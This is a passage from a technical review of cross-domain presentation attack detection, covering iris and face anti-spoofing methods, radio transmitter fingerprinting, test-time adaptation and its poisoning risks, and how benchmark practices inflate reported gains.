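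In *Generalized Iris Presentation Attack Detection Algorithm under Cross-Database Settings*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2020) used three collections of contact-lens attacks. IIITD-CLI contains indoor images from two sensors, MUIPAD contains indoor and outdoor images from one mobile sensor, and UnMIPA contains images taken in varied light with three sensors. They trained their algorithm on one collection at a time and tested it on the other two.

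| Trained on | Tested on | APCER (%) | BPCER (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIITD-CLI | MUIPAD | 6.3 | 50.7 | 28.5 |
| IIITD-CLI | UnMIPA | 8.1 | 41.9 | 25.0 |
| MUIPAD | IIITD-CLI | 18.7 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| MUIPAD | UnMIPA | 26.1 | 6.5 | 16.3 |
| UnMIPA | IIITD-CLI | 15.4 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| UnMIPA | MUIPAD | 3.3 | 8.9 | 6.1 |

The detector trained only on indoor images rejected about half of the bona fide irises in MUIPAD. Training on UnMIPA gave the lowest errors, but UnMIPA is more than four times as large as either of the other datasets. The best result, 6.1%, is not a clean test of an unseen sensor, because MUIPAD's only sensor, the MK2120U, is also one of the three in UnMIPA.

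### Mixing irises with ordinary photographs

Of these iris methods, SDDG is the most similar to MixStyle. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Single Domain Dynamic Generalization for Iris Presentation Attack Detection*. It trains on a single dataset and adds variety from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The amplitude A(k) is the strength of the wave with frequency *k*, and its phase determines where the light and dark bands fall. SDDG keeps the iris image's phase and mixes its amplitudes with those of a photograph:

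A_mix(k) = (1 − λ) · A_iris(k) + λ · A_photo(k)

The weight λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and, unlike in MixStyle, applies to the partner image.

Amplitude mixing can represent some changes that MixStyle cannot. A simple blur multiplies each amplitude by a factor H(k) between 0 and 1, which is smallest for fine detail, and leaves the phase unchanged. If the partner were a blurred copy of the same iris, the result would be:

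A_mix(k) = [(1 − λ) + λ · H(k)] · A_iris(k)

This is the same iris with an intermediate amount of blur. MixStyle applied to pixels could change only the mean, which is the zero-frequency component, and the combined strength of all the other frequencies.

The amplitudes also contain attack evidence. *Ensemble of Multi-View Learning Classifiers for Cross-Domain Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (Kuehlkamp, Pinto and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea of detecting printed irises by anomalies in their Fourier spectrum to the earliest work on the subject. SDDG can therefore weaken the evidence in an attack image. But it pairs irises only with ordinary photographs, so a bona fide iris never receives the amplitudes of a printed lens, which could happen with random shuffling.

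SDDG uses the mixed images in a meta-learning step that favours updates that also work on the altered iris images. Another block combines instance normalisation with filters whose weights depend on the image. The table compares SDDG with an ordinary ResNet-18 on three datasets from LivDet-Iris 2017.

| Source → target | Ordinary training, HTER (%) | SDDG, HTER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IIITD-WVU → Notre Dame | 7.3 | 6.0 |
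| IIITD-WVU → Clarkson | 45.7 | 19.4 |
| Notre Dame → IIITD-WVU | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| Notre Dame → Clarkson | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| Clarkson → IIITD-WVU | 29.5 | 16.7 |
| Clarkson → Notre Dame | 28.8 | 8.5 |
| Average | 23.9 | 12.9 |

Three of the six pairs account for 90% of the improvement. The meta-learning step contributed about half of the total gain, since the average without it was 18.5%. The experiment does not separate the effects of mixing and meta-learning. Plain meta-learning without mixed images reached only 20.9%, which suggests the added variety matters, but that version also lacked SDDG's image-dependent filters.

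SDDG also did better than a method that uses target data. *Few-shot One-class Domain Adaptation Based on Frequency for Iris Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) takes the coarse, low-frequency part of an image from a few bona fide target irises and the fine detail from labelled training images. The method's average HTER was 16.7%. Unlike the fingerprint method, it had no attack images from the target, which may partly explain why target data helped less here.

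Commercial detectors may be well ahead of these academic systems. Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition* (2025) reports that Dermalog had the highest accuracy in all four evaluations of LivDet-Iris 2025, ahead of about six university entries. The company itself claims 99.99% accuracy on advanced contact-lens attacks (DERMALOG, 2025), but this figure does not show how the product would perform with a camera missing from its training data.

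### Identifying a radio transmitter by its flaws

An attacker can program a Wi-Fi device to send another device's network address. Radio-frequency fingerprinting identifies a device by its hardware instead. Even two transmitters of the same model differ slightly in their oscillators, amplifiers and converters, and these flaws distort every signal they send in ways a neural network can learn to recognise. This task is identification rather than presentation attack detection, but a new receiver causes the same difficulty as a new camera.

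Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Receiver Generalization for RF Fingerprint Identification via Feature Disentanglement and Adversarial Training*, write the recorded signal as:

x = g(h(f(s)))

Here *s* is the intended signal, *f* the transmitter's distortion, *h* the effect of the path through the room and *g* the receiver's distortion. *f* and *g* are hard to tell apart because they are the same kind of distortion. For example, a receiver measures the difference between the transmitter's frequency and its own. Suppose transmitter A is 2 kHz too high and transmitter B is 5 kHz too high. An exact receiver measures 2 and 5 kHz, but a receiver that is 3 kHz too high measures −1 and 2 kHz. Transmitter B on the second receiver then looks like transmitter A on the first.

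Random style mixing would run into the same conflict as with faces, because the transmitter's flaws are the evidence the detector relies on. Mixing only recordings of the same transmitter from different receivers would avoid this conflict and, as with microphones, could simulate a receiver whose frequency response lies between theirs. Pan and colleagues had suitable recordings but took a different approach.

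### DRIFT

Their method, DRIFT, passes each signal through a ResNet-18 adapted to time series and cuts the resulting feature vector in two. One half has to identify the transmitter and the other the receiver. Three further losses encourage the separation:

- Gradient reversal removes information about the receiver from the transmitter half.
- A centre loss pulls together the receiver halves of all signals from the same receiver.
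- A separation loss increases the distance between the two halves.

Once trained, DRIFT needs only the transmitter half. The separation loss does not guarantee that the halves contain different information, since adding a large constant to one of two identical vectors also moves them apart. Even so, with four training receivers, the loss raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.6%.

Pan and colleagues trained on Wi-Fi signals from six transmitters, recorded by two to five receivers, and tested on receivers the network had not seen. For each number of training receivers, the table gives the percentage of signals identified correctly, averaged over two different sets of receivers. Adversarial alignment here means gradient reversal without DRIFT's other parts.

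| Training receivers | Ordinary training | Adversarial alignment | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.1 | 63.1 | 69.2 |
| 3 | 70.3 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 70.0 | 64.0 | 74.0 |
| 5 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 79.2 |

Overall, DRIFT gained about five percentage points over ordinary training and ten over adversarial alignment. Its best result was 80.82%, with one set of five receivers, against 77.20% for ordinary training and 67.56% for adversarial alignment. Another method that separates transmitter and receiver features reached 80.64% on the same set, so DRIFT's design mattered little there. More varied data helped at least as much as DRIFT did, since ordinary training with three receivers did slightly better than DRIFT with two.

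Gradient reversal had much the same effect as adversarial learning did with fingerprints. In a test over four days, adding it alone to a basic version of the network lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 72.5%, but adding it to the other two losses raised it from 76.9% to 79.2%. Removing sensor information seems to help only when something else preserves or adds to the evidence.

### Cancelling the receiver

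Radio offers an option that cameras usually do not, because every Wi-Fi frame begins with a known signal. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Division-based Receiver-agnostic RFF Identification in WiFi Systems*, use it to cancel the receiver's effect. Suppose that each transmitter multiplies the strength of frequency *k* by a fixed factor F(k), and the receiver multiplies it by G(k). If the same receiver records an unknown device and a reference device, and the path through the room affects all frequencies equally, then apart from a constant factor:

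[G(k) · F_unknown(k)] / [G(k) · F_reference(k)] = F_unknown(k) / F_reference(k)

The receiver's factor G(k) disappears, so one training receiver is enough. The method avoids retraining, but each new receiver must first record the reference device. A second version, for rooms that affect frequencies differently, divides one part of a frame by another part of the same frame and needs no reference device. It also cancels any transmitter flaw that affects both parts equally, so it must rely on flaws that differ between them.

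Yang and colleagues report accuracies of up to 98.5% with the first version and 94.9% with the second on a new receiver. Their devices and recordings differ from those used for DRIFT, so the figures are not directly comparable. Both studies tested the network only on transmitters it had trained on. An attacker's device would usually be new to the network, and these accuracies do not show how often the network would mistake such a device for a legitimate one.

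## Adjusting or abstaining when a new capture condition appears

MixStyle is applied only during training. If a new phone sharpens faces more than any camera in the training data did, the finished detector processes the phone's images like all the others. The detector could instead shift an unfamiliar image towards the styles in its training data, abstain from classifying it, or adjust itself using recordings from the new phone. Each option also creates an opportunity for attackers.

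### Projecting a new style onto known ones

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing*, train a face detector together with 64 style bases. Each basis is a list of channel means μₙ and standard deviations σₙ, which the network learns like its other weights. When a face arrives, the finished detector restyles its features *x* as follows:

1. Compute the feature statistics μ(x) and σ(x).
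2. Measure how similar they are to each basis: dₙ = cos(μ(x), μₙ) + cos(σ(x), σₙ).
3. Turn the similarities into weights that add up to 1: wₙ = exp(dₙ) / Σₘ exp(dₘ).
4. Average the bases with these weights: μ′ = Σₙ wₙμₙ and σ′ = Σₙ wₙσₙ.
5. Replace the statistics: x′ = σ′ · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ′.

(The paper prints μₙ in both terms of step 2, apparently by mistake.) Step 5 is AdaIN with a blend of learned styles in place of a second image. The method needs only the one face, changes no weights and uses no dataset labels.

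If a camera multiplies every feature by the same positive factor, the projection cancels the change exactly. The directions of μ(x) and σ(x) stay the same, so the weights do too, and the normalisation in step 5 removes the factor.

Two extra losses shape the bases during training. A diversity loss pushes their pairwise cosine similarity towards 0. A content loss trains each face's features, restyled with a randomly chosen basis, to resemble that face's original features more than those of other faces in the batch.

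The weights are fairly even across the bases. If an input matches one basis perfectly, with d = 2, and the other 63 have d = 0, as the diversity loss is meant to ensure, the matching basis gets a weight of e² / (e² + 63), or only about 10%. The projected style therefore probably varies little from one input to the next, which makes the method similar to instance normalisation with a learned mean and deviation.

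On the MICO protocol, the detector averaged an HTER of 8.14%, compared with 10.92% for the next-best method using the same convolutional network. The advantage was about 4.5 points on both CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack but only half a point on MSU-MFSD. With a vision transformer, it averaged 7.84%. The plain CLIP detector from Yusuf and colleagues has about half that error without any restyling, although they chose its weights using target data.

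It is unclear how much of the gain comes from the projection itself, because no experiment removes it and keeps the rest. All the versions below use it:

| Training losses | Average HTER (%) |
|---|---|
| classification and depth | 14.3 |
| with diversity loss | 13.1 |
| with content loss | 10.8 |
| with both | 8.1 |

The rule for choosing the new style also matters. Giving each face the style of the nearest source domain, as *Test-Time Style Shifting* does, raised the average to 12.6% when training used the same bases and losses. Zhou and colleagues appear to have chosen the number of bases using results on Replay-Attack, one of the two targets with the largest gains.

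### Attack evidence lost in restyling

In the earlier paper-grain example, a bona fide face and a print differed only in their feature statistics. If the projection gives both the same mean and standard deviation in a channel, that channel no longer distinguishes them. MixStyle only discourages the network from using such a difference, whereas projection removes it from every input the trained detector sees. Projection cannot restyle inputs only within their own class, as class-guided mixing does, because the detector does not yet know the class.

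The content loss offers some protection because it preserves what distinguishes one face from another, but it does not specifically preserve paper grain or moiré. Training also simulates the projection, so the classifier can learn to use evidence that survives it. The MICO results suggest that enough evidence survives to detect ordinary prints and replays, but they do not show how well the classifier would detect an attack chosen to differ from a live face mainly in its feature statistics.

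### Voting on restyled copies

Mehra, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Fly Neural Style Smoothing for Risk-Averse Domain Generalization*, use restyling to decide when a classifier should abstain. AdaIN and a decoder redraw the input in the styles of *n* randomly chosen training images, and the classifier labels each copy. If n_max is the number of votes for the most frequent class, the rule is:

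- if n_max / n < α, abstain
- otherwise, return that class

Suppose α = 0.8 and the detector classifies ten copies of a login photo. If it classifies nine as bona fide and one as an attack, the top share is 0.9 and the answer is bona fide. If the votes split seven to three, the top share is 0.7 and the detector abstains. Ten votes are a rough measure, however, because a detector that guessed independently on each copy would still give eight or more votes to one class about 11% of the time.

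Abstaining improves accuracy only if the classifier refuses inputs it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose it would get 80 of 100 images right. If it refuses 20, of which it would have got 10 right, it is correct on 70 of the remaining 80, or 87.5%. If it refuses 20 at random, accuracy stays at 80%. In the experiments, when the classifier refused only a few images, its accuracy on them was well below its overall accuracy, so the votes were useful for identifying difficult cases.

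Mehra and colleagues tested the method on three general image benchmarks (PACS, VLCS and Office-Home), not on attack detection. They compared it with a simpler rule that abstains when the classifier's highest class probability is below a threshold. The table gives results for PACS with three training domains, averaged over the four test domains. Each figure is the percentage accuracy on the images the classifier answers, averaged over all refusal rates from 0% to 100%. "Restyled" means that training also included restyled images and a loss that rewards consistent answers on them.

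| Test images | Ordinary training, confidence | Ordinary training, votes | Restyled training, confidence | Restyled training, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 94 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| in the style of paintings | 90 | 89 | 93 | 92 |
| with moderate blur, noise and similar damage | 89 | 87 | 92 | 92 |
| with severe damage | 77 | 80 | 83 | 86 |

Voting was better than the simple threshold only on severely damaged images, and training on restyled images helped more than voting. Voting helped more when the classifier was trained on a single domain, raising the figure for severe damage from 54 to 63. On VLCS, with three training domains and ordinary training, the simple threshold was better at every level of damage. According to the longer version of the paper, voting on 15 copies adds 0.26 seconds per image on the team's hardware, which included a data-centre graphics processor. It would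 probably take longer on a phone.

Choosing the style images is difficult for a face detector. If they are bona fide faces, restyling can hide the signs of a print attack. If they are attacks, restyling can make a live face look fake, as Wang and colleagues showed with AdaIN. A mixture of both may split the votes on ordinary faces. The decoder also has to reproduce printing dots and moiré accurately, although it was trained on everyday photographs and paintings.

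### When the fallback is easier to fool

A detector that abstains needs another way to reach a decision. Mehra and colleagues pass refused images to an expert, whereas a phone would more likely ask for a PIN. If the fallback is weak, an attacker may prefer to be refused. The overall chance that an attack succeeds is:

P(success) = P(accepted) + P(refused) · P(fallback fooled)

Suppose a detector that always decides accepts 8% of attacks. If it can abstain, it accepts only 2% but leaves 30% undecided, and the fallback accepts a quarter of those. The whole system then accepts 2% + 30% × 25% = 9.5% of attacks, so it is less secure even though the detector makes fewer mistakes.

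An attacker might deliberately cause a refusal with odd lighting or a smeared lens. Mehra and colleagues do not consider this case. The obvious precautions are to make the fallback at least as hard to fool as the detector, and to count refusals towards the limit on failed attempts. Asking for another picture is safer than falling back to a weak PIN, but it gives the attacker another try.

### A few labelled images

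When the new camera is known, an operator can record examples with it and use them to adapt the classifier, just as replay detectors were adapted to a new microphone array with ten minutes of audio. In *Optimal Transport-Guided Source-Free Adaptation for Face Anti-Spoofing*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this with ten labelled images per class. Their method is source-free, meaning that the operator doesn't need the original training data. It also leaves the backbone, CLIP's image encoder, unchanged, so the vendor can keep its weights secret.

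The detector represents each class by 50 learned feature vectors, called prototypes. It computes a new face's average cosine similarity to each set and chooses the class with the higher average. Adaptation moves the prototypes towards the new images of their own class. It first finds a transport plan γ with the lowest total cost:

minimise Σᵢⱼ γᵢⱼ · Mᵢⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between prototype *i* and new image *j*, and γᵢⱼ is the weight moved between them. Every prototype must send out all its weight, and every image must receive its share. A further term, omitted here, helps preserve the arrangement of the prototypes. Each prototype then moves to the average of the images it was matched with, weighted by γᵢⱼ.

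For example, suppose prototype A is at distance 0.1 from image 1 and 0.4 from image 2, while prototype B is at 0.2 and 0.3. Both are nearer to image 1. But each image has to receive half the weight, so the plan with the smallest average distance matches A to image 1 and B to image 2, giving 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.2. The opposite matching would give 0.3. The prototypes therefore spread over all the new images instead of gathering around one.

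A slower version trains a small linear classifier on features along the path from the prototypes to the new images, which the paper calls geodesic mixup. Moving the prototypes takes about 10 seconds, and training the classifier takes about 23 minutes.

| Detector | Images from the target | Average HTER on MICO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CFPL | none | 3.60 |
| Li and colleagues, before adaptation | none | 3.43 |
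| with moved prototypes | 10 per class | 3.32 |
| with an ordinary linear classifier | 10 per class | 3.22 |
| with geodesic mixup | 10 per class | 2.91 |

(The paper prints 3.21% for moved prototypes, but its four results average 3.32%.)

The abstract reports an average relative improvement of 19.17% in HTER but doesn't name the baseline. The figure matches the drop from CFPL's 3.60% to 2.91%, so it compares a detector adapted using target images with a different detector that had no access to them. Compared with the same detector before adaptation, the improvement is 15%, or half a percentage point. Other comparisons put CFPL's HTER at about 3.0%, which would leave almost no gain over it. The choice of training checkpoint has a larger effect than any of these differences, since the unadapted detector's HTER was 5.29% when averaged over its last ten evaluations, instead of 3.43%.

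A company can easily photograph its own staff, but making realistic attacks takes more work. Moving the prototypes using only bona fide images raised the average error slightly, from 3.43% to 3.60%. The error did not rise on three of the datasets, but on Replay-Attack it rose from 5.32% to 6.42%. When the new images included 3D masks, which were missing from the training data, the slower version raised AUC from 98.6% to 99.6%, so labelled examples can help with new attacks as well as new cameras.

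Each label matters because there are so few images. If one of ten "bona fide" images is really an attack, it carries about a tenth of the bona fide prototypes' total weight. The operator can check ten images by hand, but not a continuous stream of logins.

### Learning from live traffic

Test-time adaptation updates a model with the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. A common method, TENT, changes some of the weights to make the model's answers more confident. Let *p* be the probability that a face is bona fide and *z* the score before conversion to a probability. For two classes, TENT pushes the score in the direction:

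−∂H/∂z = z · p(1 − p)

where H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a print gets p = 0.6, its *z* is positive, so the update raises it further. The detector becomes more certain of its mistake, and similar prints may benefit too. Li and colleagues note that earlier face detectors which trained on their own predictions suffered from such accumulating errors.

An attacker can also submit inputs designed to damage the model for other users. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) found that even a small share of poisoned inputs could significantly reduce accuracy. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier studies gave the attacker too much power. In the attack they study, the attacker knows the original weights but not the updated ones, cannot see other users' inputs and controls only part of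 the traffic. The attacker trains a copy of the model on its answers to the attacker's queries, then uses the copy to design small pixel changes.

The table shows the error on other users' images in CIFAR10-C, a set of small, artificially damaged photos in ten classes. The last column gives the worst result from seven kinds of attack, with the poisoned inputs spread evenly over time.

| Adaptation method | No attack, error (%) | Worst attack, error (%) |
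|---|---|---|
| none | 43.8 | – |
| TENT | 19.7 | 73.9 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 72.4 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 45.2 |
| TTAC | 17.4 | 34.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 |

TENT did far worse under attack than a model that never adapts, while CoTTA and ROID got only slightly worse. Both use a moving average of the weights, so a single poisoned batch has only a small effect. This protection is incomplete, since one attack delivered in bursts raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4% on the larger ImageNet-C.

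Su and colleagues also recommend ignoring uncertain inputs, augmenting the data and randomly restoring some weights to their original values. Ignoring uncertain inputs is weak on its own, because an attacker can design inputs that the model misclassifies with high confidence. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) made 20% of each batch malicious and found that at least 15% of the inputs left after such filtering were malicious.

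Many adaptation methods recompute batch normalisation statistics from incoming data, so an attacker can shift a batch's mean by any amount with one extreme input. MedBN defends against this by using the median instead. If four ordinary inputs give the values 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a malicious one gives 100, the mean is 22.8 but the median is 4. Raising the malicious value to 1,000 moves the mean to 202.8 and leaves the median at 4. The median stays within the range of the ordinary values as long as malicious ones make up less than half of the batch.

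However, MedBN still computes the spread by averaging squared distances from the median. In the example with 100, this gives a standard deviation of about 43, so the four ordinary values become almost equal after normalisation. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which defended well but substantially reduced accuracy.

These experiments used general images and digital changes to pixels. An attacker holding a print up to a door camera controls the input less precisely, but may not need precision if the detector already accepts some prints and trains on them. The safest option for a PAD system is to adapt only on recordings that the operator has collected and labelled. If it must learn from live traffic, the operator can regularly test it on a fixed set of known attacks and restore the previous weights when it starts accepting more of them.

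## How far benchmark gains predict performance in use

Every published error rate depends on choices about the threshold, the settings and the length of training. Researchers who use the target dataset to make those choices have information that a company preparing for an unknown phone does not. Many results on the MICO protocol have this problem.

### Carrying a threshold to a new camera

Feng and colleagues set their detector's threshold at the EER point of the test set. *A visualization method for data domain changes in CNN networks* (2024) describes this as common practice in face anti-spoofing, along with choosing a threshold that meets a target on the ROC curve. The HTER at the EER point equals the EER. It measures how well the scores could separate the classes if someone knew the right threshold, and finding that threshold requires labelled attacks and bona fide faces from the new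 camera.

Suppose that on known cameras bona fide scores average 0.8 and attack scores 0.4, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A threshold of 0.6 is two standard deviations from each average, so APCER and BPCER are both about 2.3%. If a new camera lowers every score by 0.2, bona fide scores average 0.6 and the old threshold rejects half of them. Resetting the threshold to 0.4 brings both error rates back to about 2.3%. The table compares this camera with two others, with all figures in per cent.

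| Effect of the camera | BPCER at 0.6 | APCER at 0.6 | HTER at 0.6 | HTER at the best threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 99.8 |
| lowers all scores by 0.2 | 50 | under 0.1 | 25 | 2.3 | 99.8 |
| raises all scores by 0.2 | under 0.1 | 50 | 25 | 2.3 | 99.8 |
| lowers only bona fide scores by 0.2 | 50 | 2.3 | 26 | 15.9 | 92.1 |

AUC stays the same in the first three rows because the ranking does not change, so a study that reports only AUC would not show the failure. HTER at the old threshold shows the failure but not its direction. An HTER of 25% may mean that the detector is locking out half of the owners or letting in half of the attacks.

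On the last camera, HTER at the old threshold is only a point higher, but bona fide and attack scores overlap more, so no threshold brings HTER below 15.9%. When Zhang and colleagues tested a synthetic-speech detector on outside datasets, it behaved similarly, in that scores for genuine speech fell while most attacks still scored low. A useful evaluation therefore includes both a measure of ranking and the error at a threshold carried over from the training data.

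If every score shifts equally, bona fide recordings from the new camera are enough to correct the threshold. With recordings from 200 people, the estimated score below which 2.3% of bona fide scores fall would typically be off by about 0.02, giving a true BPCER between roughly 1.4% and 3.6%. On the last camera, however, the same procedure would also move the threshold to 0.4, where the detector accepts half of all attacks, and the owners would not notice the problem.

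If half of an app's users have the original camera and half have the one that lowers all scores, the best single threshold is 0.5, which gives an HTER of 8%. A threshold set for either phone alone would give 2.3%. *Spoof Face Detection Via Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training* warned in 2020 that a threshold set on source data often fits the source too closely and works less well on the target, yet thresholds set on target data are still in use.

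### Picking the epoch after seeing the test results

A network's error on an unseen dataset can rise and fall from one epoch to the next while its training loss keeps improving. In *Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain that papers since SSDG have conventionally reported results from the epoch with the lowest test error. They recalculated the results as averages over the last ten epochs for three earlier methods and their own, SA-FAS. SA-FAS keeps the source datasets apart in the features but learns one decision boundary for all of them. PatchNet, one of the earlier methods, learns to recognise fine-grained types of image patch. The figures are average HTERs on MICO, in per cent.

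| Method | Epoch with the lowest test error | Last ten epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SSDG | 11.3 | 20.5 |
| SSAN | 9.8 | 27.3 |
| PatchNet | 10.9 | 28.9 |
| SA-FAS | 7.8 | 14.1 |

Every method's error nearly doubles or rises even more between its best epoch and the end of training. The ranking also changes, as SSAN is better than SSDG at its best epoch but clearly worse at the end. SSAN's error on Replay-Attack rises the most, from 8.9% to 35.4%, with a standard deviation of eight points over the last ten epochs.

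Choosing the epoch with the lowest test error would produce part of this gap even if no epoch were really better than another. If a detector's test error varies around 20% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of ten independent readings will average about 15.4%, and the lowest of 100 about 12.5%. Neighbouring epochs have similar errors, so 100 epochs give fewer than 100 independent readings, but the bias remains substantial. It also favours unstable methods, because larger fluctuations produce lower minimums.

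In the same study, an ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 17.2% over the last ten epochs, better than SSDG, SSAN and PatchNet. The comparison is not quite fair, because the ordinary network used the training settings developed for SA-FAS. With those settings, an adversarial alignment method reached 17.9%, no better than ordinary training, while SA-FAS reached 14.3% (slightly different from the average in the table above). SA-FAS's advantage over ordinary training is therefore about three points, much less than a comparison of best epochs with an ordinary baseline would suggest.

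The last ten epochs may not be the fairest choice either. A developer could stop earlier by monitoring the error on a source dataset kept out of training, and might get better results than the final epochs give. However, the developer cannot identify the best epoch for an untested camera.

Settings can leak information in the same way. Fang and Damer tried several strengths for the intervention in CF-PAD and kept 20% because it mostly gave the lowest HTER on the four target tests. GAC-FAS, one of the strongest image-only detectors, uses different settings for each target. According to *Gradient Alignment for Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024), it trains for 150 epochs when OULU-NPU is the target but only 20 when MSU-MFSD is. The source data differ between those runs, so different settings could be legitimate, but only if they come from a rule that uses source data alone.

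### What four small datasets can measure

The four MICO datasets contain 190 people in total, and the number of people limits what a test can establish far more than the number of frames does. If a detector made no errors on the 35 people in MSU-MFSD, the true share of people for whom it fails could still be as high as 8% at 95% confidence, counting each person as one independent trial. Replay-Attack's standard test set has 80 bona fide clips, so rejecting one of them adds 0.6 points to HTER, which is about the size of many published improvements.

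The lowest published errors are now smaller than the data can support. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, I-FAS has an HTER of 0.04% on CASIA-FASD. That dataset has nine attack clips for each of 50 people, so accepting just one of the 450 would add 0.11 points to the HTER. The 0.04% was presumably calculated from individual frames, and frames from the same clip are nearly identical.

The equipment in MICO is also old. Replay-Attack's attacker used an iPhone 3GS, and the newest dataset, OULU-NPU, dates from 2017. *Learning Meta Pattern for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) adds a test called MICY, which replaces OULU-NPU with a fifth dataset, but that dataset's cameras include an iPhone 5s and its resolution is at most 1280 × 720. Current phones combine several exposures and process them heavily before an app receives the picture, and MICO contains no examples of this.

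MSU-MFSD, Replay-Attack, CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU all rely on prints and replays, so the training data nearly always include the kinds of attack used in the test. Researchers have been comparing methods on these same four targets since at least 2019. Even if each team tuned only on source data, the field would tend to publish the ideas that happen to work on these four datasets.

Some recent work tests on a wider range of datasets. *Advancing Cross-Domain Generalizability in Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) trains on all four MICO datasets and tests on CelebA-Spoof and SiW-Mv2, partly to check whether conventional MICO scores are credible. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) trains on CelebA-Spoof alone and tests on 11 other datasets, including the four MICO sets and some with mask attacks. Testing on more datasets makes a lucky result less likely, but these tests change the cameras and the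 attacks at the same time.

### Does anything beat ordinary training?

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz raised this question for general image recognition in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ordinary training with eight domain generalisation methods on seven datasets. Each method got 20 random combinations of settings, and they repeated the entire study three times with new random choices. They also compared three ways of selecting a model:

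- by its accuracy on held-back images from the training domains
- by leaving out one training domain at a time and averaging the accuracy on the domain left out
- by its accuracy on images from the target domain, which they did not consider a valid benchmark and included only for comparison

With the first way, ordinary training averaged 67.0% and the best method 67.2%. With the other two, the best method led by 0.9 and 0.5 points. Ordinary training also beat earlier published results. On PACS, for instance, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result found. The paper attributes this to a larger network (ResNet-50), strong image augmentation and careful tuning, and acknowledges that other methods might also improve with these.

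Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, contains a shortcut similar to a detector's camera shortcut. The colours of its handwritten digits are linked to the label, but the link differs between domains. When models were selected using target-domain data, invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features on which one classifier is best in every domain, reached 70.2% accuracy, against 58.5% for ordinary training. The figures were 51.8% and 52.0% when models were selected using data from the training domains. The method could apparently produce a better model, but the training data gave no way to identify it. A developer trying to remove a camera shortcut could face the same difficulty, because the shortcut raises a detector's score on held-back source images.

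Researchers have replied by questioning the study's reproducibility and by seeking larger gains under the same protocol. *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021) found that the released code and random seeds led to different settings from those behind the published results. That makes the study harder to check but does not show that its conclusion was wrong. Cha and colleagues' weight averaging was an early attempt at larger gains. More recently, *What's in a Latent?* (2025) reports an average of 66.3% over five datasets for a method that uses features from an image-generating network. Cha and colleagues had measured 64.2% for ordinary training on what appear to be the same datasets. The two-point gain is useful, but it also depends on a second large pretrained network.

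Re-running both sides of a comparison can remove most of a published gain. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) lists results on TerraIncognita, the dataset of wildlife photos, both as earlier papers reported them and as its own team reproduced them:

| Result on TerraIncognita | As published (%) | Re-run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| IB-ERM | 56.4 | 50.3 |
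| Difference | 10.3 | 1.3 |

IB-ERM adds a penalty that limits how much information the features carry. On Office-Home, the re-run version was 1.5 points worse than ordinary training.

The largest recent re-evaluation covers networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks, selected models using source data and repeated the chosen settings with further random seeds. They conclude that specialised methods bring only marginal improvements, but the gains in their tables vary by task. The best method for each task beat ordinary training by one point on sentiment analysis (66.6% against 65.6%) and by eight on detecting motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%). The more robust finding is that rankings do not carry over between tasks. A method called MBCD came first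 on kitchen videos with sound, five points above ordinary training, but last on motor faults, below ordinary training. A good result on photographs of objects is therefore weak evidence for a gain on printed faces.

*Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) counts results over the whole range of settings instead of choosing a best model. ERM++, a refined recipe for ordinary training, beat the plain version in 52.9% of runs, and the average difference was zero. Such counts are useful to a company with little time for tuning because they show how a method performs with settings nobody has optimised.

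Better backbones explain much of the remaining progress. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) trained a linear classifier on CLIP features from the pooled training domains and reached 96.7% on PACS. Giving the classifier information about the domain added only about 0.1 points with that network, and the paper describes the gain for the largest networks as marginal or saturated. In face detection, average AUC on MICO ranges from 76.6% to 96.3% across Feng and colleagues' 15 pretrained networks, while their three proposed training additions add 1.4 points. A paper that introduces a new method and a new backbone together has to test the backbone alone so that readers don't credit the method with the backbone's gains.

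### Where this leaves MixStyle

Neither Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz nor Dong and colleagues included MixStyle, so the evidence on it comes from smaller comparisons. Their results on general images disagree. Cha and colleagues found that MixStyle did clearly worse than ordinary training, but in later re-runs the two were nearly level.

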